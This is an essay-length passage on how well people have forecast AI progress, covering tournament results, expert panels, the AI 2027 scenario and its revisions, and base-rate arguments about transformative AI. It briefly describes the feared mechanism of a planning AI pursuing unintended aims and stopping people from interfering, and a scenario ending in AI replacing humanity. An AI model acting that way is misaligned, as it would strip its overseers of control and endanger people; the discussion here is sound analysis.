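Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. The typical member of each group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. This was partly because many questions were about unlikely events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, that did not happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but still did not beat extending the trend.

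Participants were too optimistic about green technology. Equipment that takes carbon dioxide out of the air captured 10,000 tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high and the experts' was 60 times too high. Both groups also expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was, and the experts were again further off. The experts therefore expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, but this made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Some of their advantage there may have come from a general optimism about their own subject.

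*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the same people's forecasts for the rest of the century. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas. They gave 20.5% for 2050 and 75% for 2100. The AI experts gave 9%, 46% and 87%, but there were only five of them.

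These long-range answers are hard to reconcile with others from the same group. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, under a definition that required cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or change the economy as deeply. About 26% of them thought AGI by 2070 was at least as likely as not, but 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, which is almost the same date. Although these forecasters can tell a 60% chance from a 70% chance in next year's election, they did not have settled opinions about when AGI would arrive.

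The tournament's organisers hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters hold particular views about the distant future. The participants who have been most and least accurate so far gave similar estimates of long-term risks, so accuracy in forecasting AI benchmarks does not show whose view of 2100 to trust.

### The expert panel

In 2025 the institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry about AI. It puts the same questions to superforecasters and the public.

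In August and September 2025, 277 experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially help to solve one. Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025). AI reached this milestone a year after the survey.

Many forecasters who gave low numbers explained that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That is a rate of 4% a year, or about 9% between the survey and the end of 2027, almost exactly the experts' median. But mathematicians had little help from AI for most of that period, and those who gave high forecasts thought AI had made the rate obsolete. Others with low forecasts noted that the prize rules require at least two years between publication and payment, although the question asked about solving a problem, not collecting the money.

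One mathematician correctly argued that Olympiad problems yield to known techniques in an afternoon, while a Millennium problem can take a career. But this difference was less useful than it seemed for predicting how long AI would need to get from one to the other. People who gave high forecasts often cited the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium problems. Their opponents quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of them. The DeepMind claim turned out to be the better guide in this case, although it came from an interested company and a different company solved a problem first.

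The experts' forecasts varied widely around the median. A quarter of the experts gave at least an even chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. It also found that the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence.

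The panel has since come to expect faster change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 in which participants rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale invented by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same figures.

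A typical group of experts now gives about a one-in-three chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as farming did, which is close to what researchers mean by transformative AI. They give an 11% chance to level 10, which is close to the larger change that Vinge had in mind.

In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives a 20% chance by 2039. It seems odd that AI would be more likely to rival agriculture by 2040 than to match professional office workers by 2039. Some of the gap arises because the first figure is an average and the second comes from medians, and a technology can be important without being able to do every job. But the comparison is still a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

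Some short-term forecasts were out of date almost immediately. Participants expected the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach 3 to 4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

### Todd's scorecard

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He now thinks he was too cautious in March 2025, when he argued that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility and critics accused him of believing AI companies' hype.

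| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
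| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 | Todd: 7% | September 2026 |
| Large effects on economic growth and jobs by now | Most people: no | No |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, while AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Someone who heard them promise something within six months and expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well.

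He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread benchmark scores by treating exponential growth as linear. If a score starts at 2% and doubles every six months, it will be 4% after six months and 64% two years later, but someone who expects two more points every six months will predict 12%.

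Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself, though he was hard on his own record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a milder result, based on a survey of forecasts for the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a test of simple computer tasks, forecasters expected 60% and AI scored 72.6%. They underestimated progress on a hacking test by 20 percentage points and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by seven points.

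Forecasters who looked one year ahead at familiar benchmarks were often close. The FrontierMath score they expected by the end of 2025 was also higher than the one Todd forecast, months later, for the end of 2026, even though Todd was among the more optimistic members of LEAP. How badly people underestimated AI therefore depends a good deal on who made the forecasts.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over programming at the leading company early in 2027 and superintelligence arriving by the end of that year. The story gives many dated figures, so readers can judge it by the same standard as the cautious forecasts.

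In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they compared its actual rate of change with the rate in the scenario. Overall, events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they revised this to about 75% in July, and in August they put it at 70–90%.

The average covers some large differences. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. The authors also concluded that AI had sped up research less in early 2025 than they had thought when they wrote the scenario. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38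 billion for its largest company.

The result depends partly on how the authors combined the numbers. They averaged within each type of prediction first, so that a type with many entries would not dominate. Weighting all the predictions equally would have given 75% in February instead of about 65%. They published the full list, so others can check it.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, its events would not be delayed for very long. An event set for the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and happen in late 2027. An event set for the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and put the scenario's 2027 events between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

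Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction. He doubted that AI would be "great" at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, and the authors' own figures for research speed suggest he was right about the date. He also argued that the full story, which ends with AI replacing humanity, needs at least eight unlikely things to happen. If each has a 5% chance and they are independent, the chance of all eight is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

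A long story is less likely than any of its parts, but that number is far too small. The steps are not independent, because an AI that can do research makes the next AI more likely. If each step had an even chance once the earlier ones had happened, the whole story would have about a 0.4% chance, a hundred million times higher. The authors also never claimed that events would follow their story exactly. Marcus expected general intelligence to take years or decades longer than the scenario suggests. Evidence since then makes a delay of decades look less likely than it did, though a delay of years still looks possible.

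### The revision of November 2026

The authors of *AI 2027* had themselves become more cautious after publishing it, and then changed their minds again. One of their milestones is an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median date for it moved like this:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
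| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the first change in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. New models had longer time horizons than expected, so the three forecasters shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one. Lowering that requirement was a judgement about what the measurements mean, and another forecaster could see the same model and keep the figure at three years.

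The group's August forecasts still had very wide ranges. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead each gave the dates by which they thought the automated coder had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. Kokotajlo's dates ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070, with a median of January 2030.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret this as AI alone speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026.

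They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks, which is only a little short of superintelligence. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development much.

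It was sensible for the group to change its forecast after a large surprise, and everyone could see how large the surprise was because the group had published its probabilities beforehand. It is harder to judge how far the forecast should have moved, because when a model gave a result less than a 4% chance, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. If the true speed-up was one of the lower values that METR also thought plausible, the result would be much less surprising.

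The group used several methods to forecast when AI would become a superhuman researcher. Extending the recent pace in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the group reran its old model and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, it got February 2027. These dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods rely on evidence from one company, so if that evidence is misleading, the forecasts based on it will all be wrong.

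Lifland and colleagues admit that they published in a hurry and could not work out why their model had just missed badly. They are still using it to predict an event months away. Their forecast deserves attention because the group's technical record is better than most, but the evidence does not justify a date as precise as February 2027.

### What these scores leave out

Forecasts of what AI would do to the economy have mostly been right so far. Todd and most other forecasters expected most of the economy to carry on much as normal for a while, and it has. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly, because its capabilities grow faster than people put them to use. He expected driverless cars to become almost universal eventually,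 but to spread one city and one set of regulations at a time. Forecasters who think like this underestimated how fast capabilities would grow, but nothing has yet shown that they are wrong to expect slow adoption.

The questions also came from people interested in AI, who tend to ask about tasks that AI cannot do yet but might do soon, because people learn little from a test that every model fails for twenty years. A new benchmark starts with low scores, so nearly all the possible surprises are upward. Fewer people wrote questions about whether AI would fix a boiler or run a nursery, and a scorecard that included them would look less one-sided. Alexander found that researchers in 2022 were also very poor at predicting which tasks AI would master first, so even someone who had correctly expected faster progress would have had trouble saying where it would happen.

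Two years of good forecasts are also weak evidence about the next twenty. From 2022 to 2026, AI companies could spend many times more on computing and quickly improve a new method of training. Forecasters who extended those trends did well, but the same approach would do badly if money, electricity or ideas ran short. Simon's and Minsky's predictions also followed a decade of impressive progress. Their failure was a good reason for caution in 2016, but it was a poor guide to how far AI would advance by 2026. The recent underestimates could likewise mislead forecasters who assume that AI will always arrive earlier than predicted.

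The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It includes the question about Bostrom and AGI, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher can be checked sooner, at the end of 2027.

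## How strong must the evidence be for a claim this large?

Nobody can check the largest claims about AI yet, so forecasters have to decide how much evidence to ask for. The usual answer is that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, a rule that the astronomer Carl Sagan made popular in 1980. Williams counts it among the basic principles of rationality. The rule is a statement about probability that anyone can put numbers into, though people often use it to end an argument.

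### The rule in numbers

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 10,000 surprising claims (1%) are true, and that a certain kind of evidence turns up for 80% of the true claims and 4% of the false ones. The evidence is therefore 20 times as likely to turn up for a true claim as for a false one. It will turn up for 80 true claims and 396 false ones, so a claim with this evidence has a probability of 80 ÷ 476, or about 17%, of being true.

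A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Evidence that is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 99. To raise the probability from 1% to 50%, the evidence would have to be 99 times as likely if the claim is true. Starting from one in a million, it would have to be nearly a million times as likely.

Strong evidence for a claim must be unlikely to appear if the claim is false, so impressive evidence can still be weak. Suppose AI had a 60% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis by now if it is about to transform the world, and a 30% chance if it is only becoming very good at mathematics. A proof would then double the odds of the transformation, raising a probability of 1% to about 2%.

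Pieces of evidence may also overlap. Two independent pieces, each 20 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, would raise a 1% probability to about 80%. But the advances that help a model prove theorems probably also help it find security flaws, so a forecaster who has already counted the theorems as evidence should give much less weight to the flaws.

### Which past cases count?

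The example started from an unexplained 1%. That number has to come from a reference class, and people who disagree about superintelligence often have different ones in mind.

Many sceptics compare the claim about AI with other predictions of imminent upheaval, such as religious prophecies and forecasts of revolution or the collapse of civilisation. Nearly all of these were false, so this comparison gives a starting probability far below 1%. However, it groups predictions by how they sound, so a prophecy based on a dream counts the same as a forecast based on measurements.

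Other people compare AI with general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, which are used in many ways across many industries. The economist Richard Lipsey and two colleagues listed 24 of them in 2005, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. They had large effects, but usually over decades or longer, as electric motors did. This comparison supports the view that AI will have large effects but slowly. It fits less well if AI can do research, because AI could then help design better AI, which electric motors could not do for electric motors.

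Believers tend to prefer a much smaller class, past changes in how fast the world economy grows. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years once they farmed, and every few decades or less once they industrialised. If another change of the same size followed, the economy would double in under a year.

The base rate for such changes depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of the economy. The farming era lasted roughly 10,000 years and ended with one change, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% per decade. But the economy doubled only about eleven times in that era, which suggests a chance of about 9% per doubling. Since the economy now doubles every 20 to 30 years, that is 3–4.5% per decade. Measuring by doublings makes sense if a larger economy makes new discoveries more likely;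 otherwise, measuring by years does.

The table applies the same evidence to each class. The first two starting probabilities are assumptions, and the others come from the calculation above.

| Reference class | Starting probability per decade | After evidence 20 times likelier if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of imminent upheaval | 0.1% | 2% |
| General-purpose technologies that transform the world quickly | 1% | 17% |
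| Changes in economic growth, counted in years | 0.1% | 2% |
| Changes in economic growth, counted in doublings | 4% | 45% |

Two people could agree completely about what AI can do today and still give answers of 2% and 45%. Neither figure from growth history deserves much trust, because each relies on a single change, from farming to industry.

David Roodman of Open Philanthropy instead fitted a single curve to the whole history of growth, in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger. Each doubling comes sooner than the last, as in the fastest version of the self-improvement loop, and the curve eventually heads for infinity. No real economy could follow it that far, but it gives a rough date for very fast growth. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* reports the result as 2043 to 2065.

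Roodman warned people to read this projection loosely because his model could not fully account for a change as large and sudden as the industrial revolution. Growth has also been fairly steady for about two hundred years. Much of the curve relies on estimates for periods when nobody measured the economy, and economists still dispute whether these older figures show one long acceleration or several separate eras.

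Averages of this kind also treat every decade alike. The philosopher Richard Chappell, in a January 2026 comment on *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, argued that superintelligence is disproportionately likely to arrive in decades that already show extraordinary progress. That is a good reason to give the 2020s a higher probability than an average decade, but forecasters should still be careful, because Simon and Minsky could have made the same argument about the 1960s.

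### Counting years of failure

Forecasters can count the failed attempts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of choosing among past upheavals for a comparison. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year this person learns only how much effort people have put into AI and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson asks what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036, counting a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a human worker.

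Davidson starts with a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 ÷ (n + 2). If each year is one attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in every year from 2021 to 2036 was:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%

Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejects this answer because the rule also gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) points out that, under this rule, researchers in 1956 should have been 91% sure of success within ten years.

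His solution is to choose a more sensible chance for the first year. If it is 1 in X, the chance after n failures becomes 1 in (X + n):

| Chance in the first year of research | Chance in 2021, after 64 failures | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

Davidson favours a range of 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, with a central value of 1 in 300. He chose it by considering how long people have taken to build other ambitious technologies and prove famous mathematical conjectures. A value of 1 in 300 amounts to saying in 1956 that AGI had about an even chance of arriving within 300 years.

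The table also helps answer the common objection that researchers have tried for decades to build AGI and failed. At Davidson's central value, 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who gave much less than 5% in 2021 must have been relying mainly on a belief that AGI would take many centuries, rather than on the failures.

Calendar years are a crude measure, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far better computers. Davidson also tried counting each 1% increase in total research time as an attempt, which gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system gave 15%. On this measure, one doubling of computing power counts as about 70 attempts. He combined the three methods, allowed a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20%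 by 2100. He considered anything from 1% to 18% by 2036 plausible.

The semi-informative priors method needs little more than an estimate of how many years people would have expected building AGI to take. They can give that estimate even though nobody made a distinct attempt in 1956. This answers one objection from a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, who called the method "useless" partly because a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning.

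A more serious weakness is that the person in isolation never learns what AI can do. In 2022 Epoch AI thought this made the near-term figures too high, because AI systems were then far from AGI. By late 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low.

### Is the burden of proof lower than it seems?

Karnofsky uses Davidson's figures to answer people who find his own forecasts too wild to take seriously. In 2021 he gave transformative AI a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He thinks this reaction usually comes from the same simple comparison we make when founders say their company will become the next Google. We think of all those that didn't, and ask what makes this one different. Karnofsky accepts that the question is fair and tries to find the right comparison for AI.

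One way to set a starting probability is to count centuries. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, the chance that this century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky replies that for most of that time there were few people and hardly any technological progress, and he settles on a starting probability of about 1 in 1,000. His final estimate is 15–30%, so he needs evidence that is roughly 180 to 430 times more likely if he is right than if he is wrong.

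Karnofsky needs much weaker evidence if he starts from Davidson's probabilities of 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. To raise the first to 50%, he needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. To raise the second to two thirds, he needs evidence that is about eight times as likely. He concludes that the burden of proof is not enormous.

Davidson's argument is convincing about the arrival of AGI this century, but less so about its consequences, because the method only estimates when people might build it. Somebody could accept a 20% probability of AGI by 2100 and still expect its effects to take decades. A forecast that AGI will make the world unrecognisable needs separate evidence about those effects.

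Karnofsky's argument also gives little support to the most urgent forecasts. He admits that steady economic growth makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036 or earlier. He thinks the steadiness may be temporary, since the economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. Growth could not continue at the present rate for more than about another 80 centuries, but that limit does not imply that the steady growth will end this decade.

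He distrusts any rule that would lead people living in the most important century to deny that they do. Such a rule would be wrong only in that century. A low starting probability is dangerous only if no evidence could overcome it.

### Default scepticism

Williams uses "default scepticism" to mean the view that we should doubt predictions of crazy things before looking at the details, because such things rarely happen. He applies it to the prediction that the largest and fastest transformation in human history will happen in the next few years.

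His argument is strongest against the speed of that prediction. The calendar-year version of Davidson's method gives a 1 in 370 chance, or about 0.3%, of AGI in 2027. The AI Futures Project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. To get from 0.3% to 35%, the evidence has to be about 200 times likelier if the group is right than if it is wrong. Counting computing power instead of years would lower that ratio, but it would still be much higher than the one Karnofsky needs for 2060.

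There is less reason for default scepticism when a claim seems "crazy" only because it is unfamiliar. Two years ago most AI researchers would have thought it crazy to expect AI to solve a Millennium problem by 2026. That reaction would have reflected what they were used to, and was a poor measure of how likely the event was.

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski made a more elaborate case for doubt in a talk in Zagreb, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016). He imagines visitors in strange robes saying that a UFO will arrive in two years. Someone who takes the inside view questions them for an hour and may come away convinced. Someone who takes the outside view notices their robes, their remote compound and their habit of speaking in unison, and concludes that they are in a cult. Cegłowski admits that he is easy to persuade, and says that late-night radio programmes used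 to make him afraid that a UFO was about to abduct him.

A convincing argument can be weak evidence if the speaker is skilled enough to make false claims convincing too. Suppose a speaker could convince you of 90% of the strange claims that are true and 45% of those that are false. Being convinced should then only double the odds you give a claim, raising a 1% probability to about 2%. The argument is stronger evidence for people who can tell good reasoning from bad in that field.

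Many of Cegłowski's other objections are about the people who believe in superintelligence. He thinks they are grandiose, and that the idea gives people who do not believe in God something much like a religion. That may explain why the idea spreads, but people can believe something true for bad reasons. His technical objections have also held up poorly. In 2016 he argued that neural networks contained nothing that could be improved repeatedly, except by retraining them on more data. METR now thinks that AI is probably responsible for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic.

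The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). It points out that many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. The example is less helpful than it looks, because someone who bet against every would-be aviator before 1903 would have won all the other bets. MIRI is more persuasive when it accepts that we should start with a low probability of living at a pivotal time. It adds that such times have happened before, citing four on Hanson's list: the evolution of animal minds, the evolution of humans, farming and industry.

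Each side also tries to put the burden of proof on the other. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport says he will worry about Tyrannosaurus paddocks once somebody convinces him that people are close to cloning dinosaurs. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) says that each generation of OpenAI's models has been more intelligent than the last, and that he knows of no compelling reason to expect progress to stop at any particular point, such as just below human level.

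Newport's approach works only if the last steps are slow enough to leave time to worry. Alexander's argument works against anyone who is sure that progress will stop soon. But if nobody knows where it will stop, forecasters should spread their probability over many possible stopping points, some of which come before superintelligence. Neither side wins by default, because a forecast of 1% is as much a claim about the world as a forecast of 50%.

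The philosopher Joe Carlsmith offers a useful check on very low estimates. If you give AI catastrophe a 1% chance, you should think there is at most a 10% chance that you will ever raise your estimate to 10%, because a 10% chance of reaching that estimate already accounts for the full 1%. Sceptics who have moved from 1% to 5% and then to 10% in a few years have either seen an unlikely run of evidence or started too low. The same check applies to people who are almost certain of disaster, who should think it unlikely that they will ever become much less worried.

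### Did people cry wolf about trains and electricity?

People once feared trains and electricity for the local harm they could do. There seems to be no record of anyone explaining how either would destroy the world, though a common reply to warnings about AI is that people once thought both would. Victorian doctors suggested in medical journals that the speed and jolting of trains could injure the brain and cause sudden madness, and some railway by-laws put "insane persons" in a separate carriage. In New York in 1889, a crowd watched an electric current kill a telegraph lineman, John Feeks, among the overhead wires. The public had good reason to fear the wires and demanded that companies bury them.

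Other fears did come with a mechanism:

| Fear | How it was supposed to happen | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb test, 1945 | The heat would make nitrogen in the air fuse in a chain reaction | Physicists calculated beforehand that it would not |
| Computers failing on 1 January 2000 | Programs that stored years as two digits would misread the date | Programmers spent years fixing them, and little went wrong |
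| The Large Hadron Collider, 2008 | The particle accelerator would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth | Physicists explained beforehand why it would not |

Warnings about AI belong in this second group because they describe a mechanism. A machine that plans better than people might pursue aims that people did not intend and stop them from interfering. According to Cegłowski, the physicists of 1945 could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave, so nobody can confirm the danger or rule it out by calculation.

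A warning can rest on a plausible mechanism and still be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist Mueller (2026) compares the fear of AI with earlier predictions by well-informed people. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would wipe out European civilisation. Chemical weapons made this plausible, but armies hardly used them in the Second World War. In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving inevitably towards a nuclear war.

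These predictions are good evidence that experts exaggerate how certain a disaster is. They are weaker evidence that the danger was small, because fear of nuclear war also made governments more careful. Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so anyone looking back would find only false alarms, however dangerous the past had been. This explanation for the false alarms does not apply to predictions that the world will become unrecognisable, because plenty of people would survive to confirm a correct one.

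Some AI campaigners have raised something close to a false alarm. A policy group's 2023 report classed models trained with as few as 10²³ operations as a possible threat to humanity's existence, although companies had already released models of that size without disaster. The group was proposing rules, not predicting a catastrophe, but listeners do not always notice the difference. Such mistakes are a reason to put less trust in the people who made them, but they are very weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do.

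### When the stakes are enormous

A small probability can still justify preparation. If a house worth £300,000 has a 1% chance of burning down, the expected loss is £3,000, and it makes sense to spend something on smoke alarms. Governments reason in a similar way about asteroids. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, a chance of about 0.02% per century. NASA nevertheless paid for surveys that have found more than 90% of the asteroids that size passing near the Earth. The surveys cost little compared with the possible damage, and astronomers learned from them where to look next.

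The same multiplication can produce absurd results. Imagine a stranger asks for the £10 in your wallet and promises to return tomorrow with something worth a quadrillion pounds to you. You put the chance that he can do this at one in a trillion. The expected gain is a trillionth of a quadrillion pounds, or £1,000, so you should apparently hand over the £10. If you lower the probability, he can promise more. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God.

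One answer is that the probability should fall as the promised reward grows, since a stranger can name a larger reward without becoming any more able to deliver it. Another is that equally remote possibilities give you reason to refuse; for example, he might be testing whether you can resist him. Few philosophers would hand over the wallet, but they have not agreed on a complete solution.

Cegłowski sees the same trick in warnings about superintelligence, which he says typically multiply enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom measures the happiness at stake in tears of joy, enough to refill the oceans every second almost forever. With so much to gain, nothing else would ever be worth working on. Cegłowski, who was born in Poland, recalls that communist governments excused everyday shortages by promising to fix the whole world first.

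This criticism applies to anyone who relies on a one-in-a-billion chance, but most prominent warnings now use far larger probabilities. Pinker (2026), a psychologist sceptical of such scenarios, writes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. Preparing for a risk of roughly that size is no stranger than insuring a house, so a critic would need to dispute Alexander's estimate rather than compare his argument to Pascal's.

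Large stakes can also lead people to claim more than they have shown. They are a reason to investigate a possibility sooner, as the physicists did in 1945, but they do not make it more likely or show that a particular measure would help. If a policy lowers the chance of a disaster from 10% to 9%, its value comes from that one percentage point, and its supporters have to give reasons to expect that reduction. Some people cite the stakes to argue for delaying superintelligence because it might kill everyone, while others cite them to argue for hurrying because it might cure most diseases.

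## What should a forecaster do with such a claim?

Nobody can score the sentence "AI will make the world unrecognisable by 2035" as it stands. A forecaster has to replace it with questions that have clear answers, give each one a probability, and decide beforehand what evidence would change those probabilities.

### Splitting the claim into questions

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, gives the example of a project by some Silicon Valley philanthropists to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. To find out whether it was likely to succeed, he asked for the chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch, a company that adapts language models for forecasting, charged him $8 and gave 7% after five minutes. Its competitor Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording.

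FutureSearch's system flagged that the United States does not routinely count colds, so the rate could halve without anyone being able to show it. A safer question would use an already published figure or name the people who will judge the answer.

The claim about 2035 could become these four questions:

1. By the end of 2029, will METR or a similar outside evaluator conclude that some AI company would lose more research by giving up its AI systems than by giving up all its human researchers?
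2. By the end of 2031, will most members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel agree that an AI outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task people do on a computer?
3. Will the World Bank report that the world economy grew by at least 10%, about three times its usual rate, in any year up to 2034?
4. In 2035, will at least two of these be true of the United States? Fewer than 60% of people aged 25 to 54 have a paid job, compared with about 80% in 2025. At least half of newly approved drugs took under two years from first human trial to approval. Public schools have fewer than half as many pupils as in 2025.

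The fourth question depends on a judgement about what "unrecognisable" means. Employment among Americans aged 25 to 54 fell only to about 70% in the worst month of the COVID-19 pandemic, so a fall to 60% would be a very large change, though still much smaller than the one Vinge had in mind. A forecaster who thinks the test is too easy or too hard should change it before giving any probabilities.

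### Multiplying the answers

The probabilities below are illustrations chosen to show the method. Each one assumes that the answers to all the earlier questions were yes.

| Question | Probability | Chance of yes to every question so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI does most AI research | 60% | 60% |
| 2. AI outperforms the best experts | 50% | 30% |
| 3. Growth reaches 10% | 25% | 7.5% |
| 4. Daily life changes | 50% | 3.75% |

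The 25% chance of 10% growth is conditional on AI already outperforming the best experts at computer work, so the forecaster has to imagine that world first. The chance would be far lower with the AI of 2026.

The result, about 4%, is the chance that everything happens in this order. Daily life could also change in other ways. Schools might empty because parents prefer AI tutors, for example, even if the economy grows at its usual rate. The forecaster should add these cases:

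- Questions 1 and 2 come true but growth stays below 10%. This has a 22.5% chance, and if daily life still changes in a tenth of such cases, it adds 2.25 percentage points.
- Only question 1 of the first two comes true. This has a 30% chance, and a 2% chance of changed daily life adds 0.6 points.
- Question 1 does not come true. This has a 40% chance, and a 1% chance of changed daily life adds 0.4 points.

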